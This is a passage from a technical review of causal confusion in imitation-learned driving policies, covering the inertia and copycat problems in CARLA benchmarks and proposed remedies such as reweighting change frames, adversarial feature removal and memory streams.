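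As evidence, Spencer and colleagues report that plain cloning does well on standard tasks once the training is good enough. With 25 demonstrations, it scored −107.8 on MountainCar against the expert's −99.6, and 3,258 on Hopper against 3,554. But they don't say whether these policies received the previous action. If they didn't, the results are for the original version of the tasks, where de Haan and colleagues also found that cloning worked given enough data.

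The two sides disagree less than they seem to. De Haan and colleagues themselves present causal confusion as an effect of distribution shift. They also found that some confounded policies caught up when trained on more demonstrations, as the limited-data explanation predicts. Adding the previous action to the input made no significant difference to GAIL, which supports the feedback explanation because GAIL learns from the consequences of its own actions and never has to determine which inputs are causes.

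The paired experiments support the causal description because they changed only one input, and the policies with that input did worse. Distribution shift affects both versions of a task, so it can't be used by itself to identify which input to remove. Spencer and colleagues also concede that a hidden confounder would lead to poor performance even with unlimited data. This could happen with real cars, since a human driver may react to something that the car's sensors miss.

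Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied this case of hidden information in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. For example, a parked van might block the camera's view of a pedestrian whom the driver can see. In the recordings, a driver who has been braking is good evidence that somebody is there. A network trained only on recordings learns to treat past actions as the expert's, so when it drives, it treats its own braking as evidence of a pedestrian even though it is no evidence at all.

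In mathematical terms, let $c$ be the hidden fact, $s_i$ the observed states and $a_i$ the past actions. A learner that mistakes its own actions for the expert's computes the probability of $c$ as

$$p_{\text{off}}(c \mid \text{history}) \propto p(c) \prod_i \pi^E(a_i \mid c, s_i)\, \mathcal{T}(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, c),$$

where $\pi^E$ is the expert's policy and $\mathcal{T}$ describes how the world responds to an action. The correct calculation leaves out $\pi^E$. It treats the learner's own actions as interventions, $do(a_i)$, and learns about $c$ only from what happened after them.

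Swamy and colleagues tested both calculations on a toy problem with five levers. The expert knows which lever is correct, while the learner receives only unreliable feedback after each pull. In some settings, the mistaken learner picked a lever at random and kept pulling it, so it was right in only a fifth of the runs even after 2,000 steps. Whether this happened depended on small changes in how often the expert or the feedback was wrong. The learner that treated its own actions as interventions matched the expert whenever the feedback contained any information.

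A similar pattern appeared with two simulated running robots whose target speed the expert could see from the start. On one robot, the learner received only a signal of whether it was above or below the target speed. On the other, it received the target speed, but only at step 200. Giving a cloned policy the last five time steps made it perform worse. The same history did not cause a sharp decline with DAgger, a method in which the expert labels the situations the policy reaches.

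Swamy and colleagues combine the two views. They agree with Spencer and colleagues that the harm comes from feedback, but attribute the underlying mistake to causal confusion, because the learner treats its own action as evidence about the world. They also prove that in some problems with hidden information, a policy trained only on recordings may never recover from its early mistakes. They conclude that it is hard to guarantee that a remedy will work if it never lets the policy act. The CARLA results for OREO and GABRIL suggest that such remedies can still help, but each network has to be tested by letting it drive.

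## Cars that stop and do not restart

De Haan and colleagues had to print the previous action on the game screen to give their policies a misleading cue. A driving network often gets a similar cue from the car's speedometer. The network needs the speed to decide whether to accelerate or brake, and a single camera image doesn't show it. Codevilla and colleagues therefore kept the speed as an input in their 2019 study, as in their 2018 tests. Some of the cars that their network drove in CARLA stopped and never set off again. The researchers attributed this inertia problem to causal confusion, because low speed and not accelerating go together in the recordings.

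### One red light, frame by frame

The recordings contain ten frames per second. Suppose the expert waits at a red light for 30 seconds and presses the throttle as soon as it turns green, and the car starts to roll one frame later.

| Frame (invented example) | Light | Speed | Expert's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 300 | Red | Zero | No throttle |
| 301 | Green | Zero | Throttle |
| 302 onwards | Green | Rising | Throttle |

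The speed is zero in 301 of these frames, and the expert does not accelerate in 300 of them. The rule "if the car is standing still, don't accelerate" is therefore right in 99.7% of those frames, even though it doesn't use any information about the traffic light.

A network that drives by this rule makes no mistakes in the first 300 frames. In frame 301 the light is green but the speed is still zero, so the network doesn't accelerate. In the recording, the car was moving by frame 302, but with the network driving it is still stopped, so the network receives the same input as in frame 301 and again doesn't accelerate. The rule is wrong in only one frame of the recording, but when the network drives, that error repeats until the trip runs out of time. Unlike the copycat problem, this failure doesn't require information from earlier frames.

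A trained network is unlikely to follow an absolute rule that a stopped car stays stopped. It combines the speed with the image, and the car restarts if the green light influences the output more than the zero speed does.

### The NoCrash tests

Codevilla and colleagues recorded an expert program driving in one of CARLA's two towns and kept 100 hours of the recordings. They trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of this data and tested them on NoCrash, a new benchmark with heavier traffic than the original CARLA tests. The car attempts 25 trips in empty streets, regular traffic and dense traffic. A trip fails if the car collides or does not reach its goal in time. The tests covered the training town and a second town, each with familiar and with new weather.

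A failure counted as inertia if the car stood still with no throttle for at least 8 seconds before the time limit. A car properly waiting at a red light when its time ran out could also meet this criterion, but something else would already have made it late.

Codevilla and colleagues show in graphs that inertia failures rose with the amount of training data. One graph averages four training runs for each amount. The exact rates in their appendix are for timeouts, which include cars that ran late for other reasons.

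| Trips that timed out | Empty streets, 10 hours of data | Empty streets, 100 hours | Regular traffic, 10 hours | Regular traffic, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 1.3% | 2.3% | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| Training town, new weather | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| New town, familiar weather | 12.7% | 7.7% | 12.0% | 10.3% |
| New town and new weather | 4.0% | 42.0% | 6.0% | 28.0% |

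In empty streets in the new town and weather, the success rate fell from 91% to 55%, and additional timeouts account for the whole drop. In the other conditions, timeouts changed by no more than five percentage points, and in the new town with familiar weather they fell. The timeout rates are averages over repeated tests, not over several training runs, so chance in training may have contributed. Codevilla and colleagues describe two networks trained on the same 10 hours of data with different random seeds. One collided more often, while the other often stopped, even when there was no danger.

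They attribute the harm from more data to its variety growing more slowly than its most common behaviour. All 100 hours come from a town with 2.9 kilometres of road, so extra hours mostly add more waiting at the same junctions. This is compatible with Spencer and colleagues' argument that a cloned network learns to ignore a misleading cue if it has enough data of the right kind. The network trained on 100 hours rarely timed out in the training town. In unfamiliar streets and weather, the image was probably a less reliable guide, while a speed of zero was the same input as in training.

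Spencer and colleagues also blamed networks that are too weak to represent the expert's rule, and one NoCrash result fits that explanation. An older, smaller network did worse when trained on the new recordings than when trained on simpler data. According to Codevilla and colleagues, it fitted only the stretches where the expert was stopped at traffic lights.

### Predicting the speed from the image

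To reduce inertia, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's current speed from the camera image. The network's image layers turn each image into 512 numbers. The control branch combines these numbers with the measured speed and outputs the driving commands, while a new branch predicts the speed from the 512 numbers alone. Training on both tasks adjusts the same image layers.

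Since a single image doesn't show motion, the speed branch can only predict speed well by learning which scenes go with which speeds. The expert drives at 35 kilometres per hour on a straight road, slows to about 15 in turns and stops at red lights. To predict these speeds, the image layers have to represent free space, curves and the state of traffic lights, which also matter for driving. When a light turns green, the image layers' output should then indicate a scene in which the car normally moves. The control branch can use this output to accelerate despite the zero speed, although it can still rely on the speed reading.

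| NoCrash success rate | Training town and weather, without speed branch | Same, with speed branch | New town and weather, without speed branch | Same, with speed branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty streets | 92% | 97% | 66% | 90% |
| Regular traffic | 72% | 83% | 54% | 56% |
| Dense traffic | 28% | 42% | 13% | 24% |

In the new town and weather, the gain was largest in empty streets, where the car can fail only by hitting a fixed object or running out of time. In regular traffic, the gain was no larger than the variation between test runs. The gain is measured in success rates, which don't show how much of it came from cars that restarted. Codevilla and colleagues call the branch "not a final solution" and still observed inertia with it.

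They did not report a NoCrash test of the same network without the speed input, which would have been the most direct way to find out whether that input kept the cars from restarting.

### Stuck without a speedometer

Chitta, Prakash and colleagues (2022) made this comparison using TransFuser, a later CARLA network. It combines camera images with data from LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, and plans the car's next four positions. Its standard version receives sensor data from a single moment, but not the car's speed.

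The researchers added a hand-written rule to the controller to free stuck cars. If the car hasn't moved for 55 seconds, longer than they expected it to wait at a red light, the controller sets a target speed of 4 metres per second for 1.5 seconds, which moves the car forward by at most about 6 metres. The rule doesn't apply if the LiDAR detects anything in a small area directly in front of the car.

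They tested the network with and without the speed input, and with and without the creeping rule, on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres each. The driving score is again route completion with deductions for collisions and traffic offences.

| Speed as an input | Creeping rule | Route completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 78.3% | 46.4 |
| No | Yes | 92.3% | 56.7 |
| Yes | No | 64.3% | 37.3 |
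| Yes | Yes | 86.2% | 45.4 |

Without the creeping rule, adding the speed input reduced route completion by 14 percentage points, as expected if speed is a shortcut cue. But the rule also raised completion by 14 points when the network had no speed input, so those cars had been getting stuck too. Chitta and colleagues conclude that something besides the speed input, such as an imbalance in the training data, may be a key cause of inertia.

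The result without the speed input and with creeping comes from the best of three training runs, which weakens the comparison. But even the worst of the three had a driving score of 49.5, higher than the 45.4 with the speed input.

A network without a speed reading could still learn from the view to stay stopped. Most recorded frames from just behind a stop line, or a few metres behind another car, probably show the expert waiting. While the car and everything around it are still, the network keeps receiving nearly the same input and producing nearly the same plan. Making the car creep forward changes the view, which may be why such a crude rule works.

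### Setting the speed from other vehicles

Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, tried to base the car's speed only on its causes. They considered de Haan and colleagues' search over causal graphs too expensive for driving. In their system, known as CIM, an existing imitation network plans the path and a separate part sets the speed:

1. A network compresses a top-down drawing of the surrounding vehicles into 128 numbers, which should each describe a different feature of the scene.
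2. A statistical test selects the numbers that help to predict the expert's speed.
3. A small network predicts the next speed from the last three values of each selected number.
4. A controller accelerates if the predicted speed is higher than the current speed, and brakes otherwise.

The test in step 2 uses Granger causality. It counts a number $Z_i$ as a cause if predictions of the speed have a larger error without its past values:

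$$\text{error}(\text{speed} \mid \text{all past data}) < \text{error}(\text{speed} \mid \text{all past data except } Z_i).$$

Only two of the 128 numbers passed. To interpret them, the researchers changed one at a time and turned the result back into a drawing. Changing one number moved the cars in front and behind, and changing the other altered how many cars were ahead.

Only step 4 uses the car's current speed, and there it has the opposite effect from the shortcut. If the road is clear and the predicted speed is high, a current speed of zero makes the controller accelerate the car.

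Samsami and colleagues tested the system on 100 trips in each of two CARLA towns and counted a trip as an inertia failure if the car spent at least 15 seconds at near-zero speed before the time limit. They compared the system with two earlier imitation systems, DIM and RIP, and with a car that follows DIM's path at constant speed.

| Method | Training town: inertia | Training town: collisions | Second town: inertia | Second town: collisions |
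|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0% | 71% | 0% | 71% |
| DIM | 40% | 25% | 30% | 44% |
| RIP | 42% | 35% | 43% | 40% |
| CIM | 6% | 14% | 7% | 31% |
| CIM with all 128 numbers | 4% | 18% | 4% | 38% |
| CIM with less separated features | 77% | 4% | 68% | 12% |

The constant-speed car never gets stuck but collides in most trips, so a low inertia rate means little without the collision rate. CIM had lower inertia and collision rates than DIM and RIP.

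However, selecting the causes did not produce the low inertia rate, because the version that used all 128 numbers got stuck slightly less often, although it collided more. The system's design is a more likely reason. The 128 numbers describe other vehicles, so the car's own speed was never a candidate cause, and the controller responds to a low speed by accelerating. The version in the last row used an ordinary compression network, whose numbers each mix several features of the scene. It had the same controller and still got stuck in most trips, which is further evidence that a car can stand still for reasons other than its speed reading.

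CIM also has no information about traffic lights. Samsami and colleagues left it out because their towns were busy enough that a car near a light usually had another car ahead of it. Their system can therefore learn to restart when the car in front drives off, but the results don't show what it would do as the first car at a red light.

### Teaching the network why the expert stopped

Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, kept the speed as an input and added the expert's reasons for stopping to the training. Recordings of human drivers don't contain these reasons, but the NoCrash expert was a program, and its recordings include three numbers between 0 and 1 for each frame that show how much it was slowing for a traffic light, a pedestrian or another vehicle.

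Their network is a transformer, a design built from attention layers, that divides the image into 72 parts. It receives the speed and the previous steering, throttle and brake values as one additional item, the state token. The first stage learns to predict the three reasons for stopping. It then passes an updated state token, which includes this stop-or-go information, to a second stage that outputs the driving commands.

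Cultrera and colleagues compared this network with a single-stage version that had no stop-or-go training, using the 8-second criterion for inertia. In the training town and weather, inertia failures fell from 17% to 1% in empty streets, from 9% to 1% in regular traffic and from 16% to 6% in dense traffic.

They report a fall from 40% to 8% on empty streets in new weather. The 40% can't be a share of all trips, because the single-stage network completed 72% of them. Their breakdown of failures gives more plausible timeout rates of 20% and 4%, exactly half the reported figures. The same breakdown lists only 2% for Codevilla and colleagues' network with the speed branch, so the improvement is large compared with the single-stage network but not with earlier work. They also tested for inertia only in the training town, although the 100-hour network had timed out most often in the new town.

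The single-stage network got stuck most often in empty streets. In new weather, it timed out in 20% of trips in empty streets, compared with 10% in regular traffic and 11% in dense traffic. Cultrera and colleagues suggest that moving traffic helps a stalled car restart, because the changing scene can change the network's decision. This fits the idea that a stationary car in a stationary scene keeps receiving the same input. But collisions ended 34% of trips in regular traffic and 57% in dense traffic, compared with 8% in empty streets, which means many cars in traffic crashed before they could get stuck.

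Cultrera and colleagues also examined the network's attention. In the first stage, the attention maps highlighted small details such as traffic lights and pedestrians, while in the second, attention was spread over junctions and roadsides. At a red light, the second stage gave a large weight to the state token. When the light turned green and the car began to turn, the weight shifted to the image.

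By the second stage, the state token contains the stop-or-go information and the previous commands as well as the car's speed. We therefore can't tell from the large attention weight on this token whether the network stays stopped because the speed is zero or because of the other information.

Their ablations give clearer evidence that the car's state was useful. When they trained the network with random numbers in place of the state token, its success rate in the training town and weather fell from 90% to 50% in regular traffic and from 50% to 20% in dense traffic. When they kept the state token but removed the stop-or-go training, the rates fell to 56% and 28%. In this network, the speed and previous commands helped mainly when the network was also trained on the reasons for stopping. This may explain why the speed input made TransFuser worse, since TransFuser was not trained on those reasons.

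The full network still got stuck occasionally, and Cultrera and colleagues inspected 50 trips in which this happened at traffic lights. They took the network's internal features for the part of the image with the most attention, searched the training images for the parts with the most similar features, and checked what those parts showed. For cars stuck at a green light, the closest matches contained a red light in 56% of cases, a pedestrian crossing in 18% and a vehicle in 3%.

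In many of these cases, the network had probably mistaken the scene for one in which it should stop. The car's behavior looks the same as inertia, but the remedy would be better perception. However, similar features don't prove what caused the stop. Changing the traffic light in the image would have been a stronger test.

Misread traffic lights may also have contributed to the 2019 results. The 100-hour network timed out most on empty streets in the new town and new weather, where 78% of its traffic-light crossings were on red. It evidently had trouble recognising the lights, and the 8-second criterion can't distinguish a car that mistakes green for red from one that stays put because its speed is zero.

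### Standing still in a current benchmark

Bench2Drive is now the dominant closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving. It has 220 CARLA routes, each built around one difficult situation, and reports both a driving score and a comfort score. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) tested eight driving models on the benchmark and found that the comfort score mostly measures how long a car stands still.

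The benchmark divides each trip into one-second segments. A segment counts as comfortable if the car's acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits based on human driving. A stationary car always meets these limits, so every segment it spends stopped counts as comfortable. A moving car almost always fails because of errors in the code. For example, the turning limits are in radians, but the simulator reports degrees, so the code treats every turn as about 57 times faster than it is.

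| Model | Time standing still | Original comfort score | Corrected comfort score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 47.6% | 46.0 | 37.2 | 46.2 |
| UniAD | 45.7% | 39.3 | 72.9 | 37.6 |
| SimLingo | 32.2% | 31.7 | 25.9 | 87.7 |
| PDM-Lite | 20.4% | 22.8 | 35.8 | 96.6 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7.1% | 7.8 | 50.3 | 87.2 |

Across all eight models, the correlation between comfort and time standing still was 0.97. Correcting the code reduced it only to 0.66, because each second a car stood still still counted as a comfortable segment. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then replaced the one-second segments with 100 sections of equal length per route, so that standing still no longer added to the comfort score, and the correlation fell to 0.06.

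The driving score penalises a stuck car, because the benchmark ends the trip and the car loses points for the unfinished route. UniAD and VAD, two widely cited end-to-end networks, stood still the longest and had the lowest driving scores. These scores don't show why a car stopped. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner with direct access to the simulator's data, had the highest driving score and still stood still for a fifth of the time, so ordinary waiting probably accounts for much of the time the cars stood still. The additional time for UniAD and VAD could come from inertia, misread scenes, or cars that steered off the road and couldn't continue.

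Poor steering may well explain UniAD's standing times. Bench2Drive's default controller often overrides a model's steering and steers toward the next point on the route instead. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues turned this override off on a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. The standing times in the table come from tests with the override off.

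They also tested a program that ignores all sensors, drives at a constant 5 metres per second and steers towards the route points. It scored 48.6 on the same ten routes, close to the scores of UniAD and VAD with the default controller, even though it never has to decide when to restart. To detect inertia, a benchmark would have to record how long a car stands still after the light turns green and the road ahead is clear.

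## Networks that repeat the previous action

De Haan and colleagues gave their policies the previous action directly, as an extra number or a digit on the screen. A driving network that receives several camera frames can often infer the previous action from them. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) named this the copycat problem, in which the network recovers the driver's previous action from its recent observations and repeats it.

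Engineers give the network several frames because a single image doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving, or that a pedestrian has just walked behind a van. But successive frames also show what the driver was doing. If two of them are identical, the car is standing still, so the driver was probably braking. If the roadside passes more slowly from one pair of frames to the next, the driver was slowing down. Wen and colleagues expect networks to copy the previous action when the expert's actions rarely change and the observations make past actions easy to recover.

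### One change in 300 frames

Suppose a recording has 300 frames. The driver brakes at a red light for the first 200 and presses the throttle for the last 100, after the light has turned green. If the driver was already braking before the recording began, the rule "repeat the previous action" is wrong only in frame 201, where the driver switches from brake to throttle. In the other 299 frames it is right without using the traffic light.

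A network that repeats its previous action copies its braking from frame 200 into frame 201 and every frame after that, so the car never sets off.

This behavior looks like the inertia problem, in which low speed is the cue. But a copying network can also fail to stop. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) give the example of one that brakes late or not at all when a person steps into the road.

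### Measuring how predictable the actions are

To test for copying, Wen and colleagues measured how well a policy's past actions predict its next one:

1. Let the expert and the cloned policy each perform the task, and record their actions.
2. For each of them, train a small network $\psi$ to predict every action from the nine before it, without any observations.
3. Compare the two prediction errors on trajectories held back from this training.

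The error for a policy $\pi$ is

$$\text{error}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\big(\psi_\pi(a_{t-1},\dots,a_{t-9}) - a_t\big)^2.$$

If the clone's error is lower than the expert's, its actions follow more predictably from its earlier ones than the expert's do.

On Hopper, the one-legged robot, the error was 0.00860 for the expert and 0.00107 for the clone. The clone's actions were also more predictable on the other five tasks. The ratio of the expert's error to the clone's was smaller for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner (0.0981 against 0.0297), and larger for Humanoid (0.693 against 0.018). Some of the HalfCheetah clones never started to move. A walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent.

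All six tasks used simulated robot bodies. The policies received joint positions at the current and previous time steps but no velocities. Wen and colleagues used the example of a car at a traffic light to explain the problem but did not test a car until 2021.

The test measures repetition, which can have causes other than copying the previous action. If the expert's actions contain random noise, a clone that averages over the noise will be more predictable than the expert even if it responds to everything it should. Failure can also cause repetition, since a robot that has fallen over or never started may produce monotonous actions. Wen and colleagues found that clones scored worst relative to the expert on the tasks where they were most predictable. Both copying and monotonous behaviour after a failure would produce this pattern.

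A network that copies its previous action relies too much on earlier observations, but it can still perform better with them than without them. In five of the six tasks, the clones scored higher with two time steps than with one. For HalfCheetah, the average score rose from −38 to 820, still below the expert's 1,336.

In *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained driving networks on the 100 hours of CARLA recordings from the NoCrash study, giving them the current frame and the six before it. The prediction error was 1.60 for the expert's actions and 0.97 for the network's, in units of $10^{-2}$. Without the car's speed as an input, the network's figure fell to 0.74. The gap is much narrower than for Hopper but in the same direction. It appeared even though all the networks had Codevilla and colleagues' speed-prediction branch, which should reduce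 inertia.

### When copying gives the lower error

Wen and colleagues derived a condition under which training favours copying. Let $\psi^*$ be the best policy that uses only past actions. Call a frame a change frame if $\psi^*$ predicts its action badly, and let $\epsilon_{CP}$ be the share of such frames. If $\psi^*$ has an error of one in every change frame and zero elsewhere, its average error is $\epsilon_{CP}$.

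Now let $\theta^{R*}$ be the weights with which the network would drive best. This network doesn't match the expert perfectly, because the recordings contain noise, training is imperfect, the network may be unable to represent the expert's rule, and the best driving isn't always the closest imitation. Training minimises the imitation error, so it prefers copying to the best driver if

$$\text{MSE}(\theta^{R*}) > \epsilon_{CP}.$$

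In the example above, $\epsilon_{CP}$ is 1/300, or about 0.33%. A network that uses the traffic light and misjudges it in three of the 300 frames has an error of 1%, which is worse than copying. To do better than copying, it would have to misjudge the light in fewer than one frame in 300. Copying's advantage therefore grows as the expert's action changes less often and as the images become harder to interpret.

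Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the argument isn't fully rigorous. They use a uniform error of one for convenience. They also assume that training easily finds the copying solution because it is simple, and that there is enough data for errors on held-out recordings to behave like training errors. The condition compares only two policies, and they note that a third might drive better than the copying policy and have a lower error.

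Their own CARLA results include such a case. When the networks received the car's speed, the results fit the condition. A network trained with extra weight on change frames drove better than the ordinary one but had a higher unweighted training error (1.74 against 1.55, in units of $10^{-2}$). Without the speed input, however, the extra-weight network drove better and also had the lower unweighted error (1.67 against 2.17). Ordinary training minimises exactly this error, so it should have found that solution, but it did not. Wen and colleagues were surprised and suggest that the shortcut can also arise from the way training searches for a solution. In that setting, copying was probably easier to learn, even though it fit the recordings less well.

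### An adversary that removes the previous action

The 2020 remedy is designed to remove information about the previous action from the network's internal features. An encoder $E$ turns the observations into features $e_t$, and a decoder $F$ turns the features into an action. A third network, the adversary $D$, is trained to predict the previous action from the features, while the encoder is trained to make this prediction difficult.

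Removing everything about the previous action would go too far. In 299 of the 300 frames the previous and the current action are the same, so features that hide one also hide the other. Wen and colleagues therefore give the adversary the current action $a_t$ as well. The adversary can then guess the previous action from $a_t$ in almost every frame, and the encoder has no reason to hide information that the two actions share. It only has to hide what the features reveal about the previous action beyond that. The full objective is

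$$\min_{E,F}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F(e_t), a_t)\big] + \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(p_E(e_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) - \alpha\,\ell\big(D(\mu_{e_t}, a_t),\, a_{t-1}\big).$$

The first term is the usual imitation error. The second penalizes the amount of information in the features, which the encoder samples randomly around a mean $\mu_{e_t}$. The last term is the adversary's error, which the encoder is trained to increase and the adversary to reduce. The constants $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ set the weights of the penalties.

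On Hopper, this raised the average score from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. Wen and colleagues then used a probe, a small network that predicted the previous action from the policy's features and the current action. Its error, in units of $10^{-3}$, was 0.38 with the ordinary clone's features and 5.97 with features trained against the adversary. The error from the current action alone was 5.00, so the adversary had removed nearly all the extra information about the previous action. Choosing the policy with the lower held-out error would have meant picking the ordinary clone (0.89, against 9.48 for the one trained against the adversary), even though it scored worse on the task.

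The method worked less well with camera images. Wen and colleagues reported no significant improvement with images in 2020, and the adversary raised the success rate by less than three percentage points in their 2021 driving tests.

### Extra weight on change frames

The 2021 remedy leaves the network alone and changes the weight of the training examples. Wen and colleagues first train a small network $\psi^*$ to predict the expert's actions from past actions alone. Its squared error in each frame, the action prediction error, shows how unexpected the expert's action was:

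$$\text{APE}_t = \big(\psi^*(a_{t-1}, a_{t-2}, \dots) - a_t\big)^2.$$

They then train the driving network on a weighted imitation error,

$$\min_\theta \sum_t f(\text{APE}_t)\,\big(\pi_\theta(\tilde{o}_t) - a_t\big)^2,$$

where $\tilde{o}_t$ stands for the current and earlier observations and $f$ gives more weight to frames with a larger APE. In CARLA, the tenth of frames with the largest APE counted five times and the rest once. These frames then made up about 36% of the total weight.

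In the 300-frame example, giving the single change frame a weight of five raises the copying rule's error to 5/304, or 1.6%. If the network that uses the light makes its three mistakes in ordinary frames, its error is 3/304, or 1.0%, which is now lower than the copying rule's. Computing the APE requires only the recordings, whereas Spencer and colleagues' reweighting needs a simulator.

Wen and colleagues tested each method on 100 trips in NoCrash's dense traffic. They trained three networks per method and ran each through the test three times. DAgger received 120,000 extra labels from the expert.

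| Method | Success, with speed input | Collisions per 100 trips | Success, without speed input | Collisions per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 42.7% | 48.4 | 9.2% | 84.7 |
| Six earlier frames added | 33.0% | 52.1 | 25.7% | 60.9 |
| Random dropout of earlier frames | 34.0% | 60.2 | 25.3% | 66.8 |
| Adversary | 35.7% | 50.3 | 27.4% | 59.2 |
| DAgger | 35.2% | 60.0 | 28.3% | 62.7 |
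| Extra weight on change frames | 43.4% | 42.6 | 36.8% | 45.3 |

With the speed input, adding earlier frames lowered the success rate by almost ten percentage points. However, the single-frame result has a standard deviation of 8.7 points, so the harm is less certain than the averages suggest. With the extra weight, the network only recovered the single-frame network's success rate, although it had fewer collisions. Wen and colleagues think the earlier frames could have added little in this traffic beyond the car's own speed.

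The results without the speed input are more informative. Without that input, the network needed the earlier frames, and when it didn't have them the car averaged 35 kilometres per hour and crashed on most trips. But the network still used the earlier frames badly. Extra weight on the change frames raised the success rate by another 11 points and cut collisions by a quarter, with the same inputs and network design. In one example, the ordinary network drives straight into a slow car ahead, while the reweighted network slows down.

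The weights need tuning. When the change frames were weighted too heavily, some networks learned ordinary driving so poorly that they could not stay in their lane. Noisy recordings could also cause problems, because an erroneous action is hard to predict too and would receive extra weight. Training uses only recordings, but Wen and colleagues chose the weights through closed-loop tests, in which they let the trained policies act and compared their rewards.

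### A memory stream that predicts the change

Chuang and colleagues split the network into two streams. The policy stream receives only the current image, from which the previous action is hard to infer. The memory stream receives both the current and earlier images and passes a set of features $m_t$ to the policy stream, which combines them with the current image to output the driving action.

The memory features should help to predict the current action without containing the previous one. In terms of information theory, the aim is to maximise $I(m_t; a_t \mid a_{t-1})$, the amount that $m_t$ reveals about the current action to somebody who already knows the previous one. This is hard to compute, so Chuang and colleagues use the change in action, $r_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$. Once $a_{t-1}$ is known, learning $a_t$ and learning $r_t$ amount to the same thing, so

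$$I(m_t; a_t \mid a_{t-1}) = H(r_t \mid a_{t-1}) - H(r_t \mid m_t, a_{t-1}) \;\ge\; H(r_t \mid a_{t-1}) - H(r_t \mid m_t),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. The inequality holds because knowing $a_{t-1}$ in addition to $m_t$ can't increase the uncertainty about $r_t$. The first term on the right depends only on the recordings. To raise the whole expression, it is therefore enough to train the memory stream to predict $r_t$.

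In the 300-frame example, the change in action is zero in every frame except frame 201. It is zero during both steady braking and steady acceleration, so recording which one the driver was doing barely helps the memory stream predict it. A memory stream that always predicted zero would be right in 299 frames. It would be useless, but it wouldn't pass the shortcut on to the policy stream.

A stop-gradient layer between the streams prevents the policy stream's errors from altering the memory stream during training. Without this layer, training could adjust the memory features to carry the previous action. Chuang and colleagues say their objective doesn't guarantee that all information about that action is removed.

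They tested the network in CARLA without the speed input. The table gives the results in dense traffic as trips out of 100, averaged over three trained networks.

| Method | Training town: success | Collisions | Timeouts | New town: success | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 13.1 | 76.4 | 11.1 | 2.0 | 73.0 | 22.3 |
| Earlier frames added | 34.1 | 30.2 | 36.1 | 15.3 | 43.3 | 52.0 |
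| Extra weight on change frames | 41.9 | 33.9 | 24.8 | 16.3 | 48.3 | 38.0 |
| Memory stream | 52.0 | 25.0 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 50.3 | 30.7 |

The memory stream had the highest success rate in both towns. In regular traffic in the training town, it succeeded in 78.1 trips and collided in 6.8, compared with 67.1 and 11.1 for the ordinary network with earlier frames. Many of the ordinary network's failures were cars that had stopped for an obstacle and did not restart, which fits its high number of timeouts. In the new town's dense traffic, the memory stream had fewer timeouts but more collisions than the ordinary network, perhaps because a car that keeps moving has more opportunities to crash. (The new-town counts add up to more than 100 for some methods, so they are best taken as approximate.)

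Much of the method's gain may come from keeping the earlier frames out of the policy stream, and less from the choice of what the memory stream predicts. In further tests, Chuang and colleagues trained the memory stream to predict the previous action itself. This should have brought back the copycat problem, because the method tries to remove that information, but the success rate in the training town was still 47.0, with a standard deviation of 5.1. A two-stream network that received the earlier frames in both streams and had no special memory objective succeeded in only 23.7 trips.

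### What the probe and the attention maps added

Researchers suspected the copycat problem because policies with access to history predicted recorded actions better but performed worse when they acted. No one discovered it by inspecting a network's internals. Wen and colleagues (2021) identified copying only from the actions and from where along a recorded drive the errors occurred, without a saliency map or a probe of the network's features.

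Chuang and colleagues used one probe, one set of saliency maps and one input ablation, each to compare an ordinary network against remedies for a fault they already knew about.

The ablation is the most direct of the three. It used recorded frames in which the car was moving and the network's output was to keep going, and replaced all the earlier frames with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to have been standing still. The ordinary network switched to stopping in 40.9% of these cases, the network with extra weight on change frames in 23.0%, and the network with a memory stream in 16.2%. The current image was unchanged, so the earlier frames caused the switch. But identical frames indicate zero speed as well as a previous action of not moving, and the test can't separate the two cues.

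For the probe, they trained a small network to predict the previous action from the features, so a higher error means that the features contain less information about that action. The error, in units of $10^{-2}$, was 4.83 for the ordinary network, 5.04 for the extra-weight network and 7.50 for the memory features. This confirmed that the memory stream did roughly what they had designed it to do. The extra-weight network had almost the same error as the ordinary one, although it succeeded in more trips and switched to stopping about half as often in the ablation. Its features still contained the previous action, but its output depended less on that action, which the probe does not measure.

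The saliency maps came from Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that contribute most to an output. On a few recorded frames with traffic lights, the maps for the memory-stream network highlighted the light, while those for the other two highlighted parts of the road. These maps are only illustrations, and a highlighted patch of road doesn't show that a network is repeating its last action. In the driving tests, which are better evidence, the memory-stream network crossed junctions on green 66.3% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the extra-weight network and 30.6% for the ordinary one.

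### Newer policies that copy too little

Later work on robot arms found the opposite fault in diffusion policies, a newer kind of policy that starts with random numbers and refines them in several steps into a short sequence of actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied a version of the predictability test to these policies on three simulated tasks. They predicted each action from only the one before it, then divided the prediction error for the expert's actions by the error for the policy's. A ratio above one indicates that the policy copies its previous action too much.

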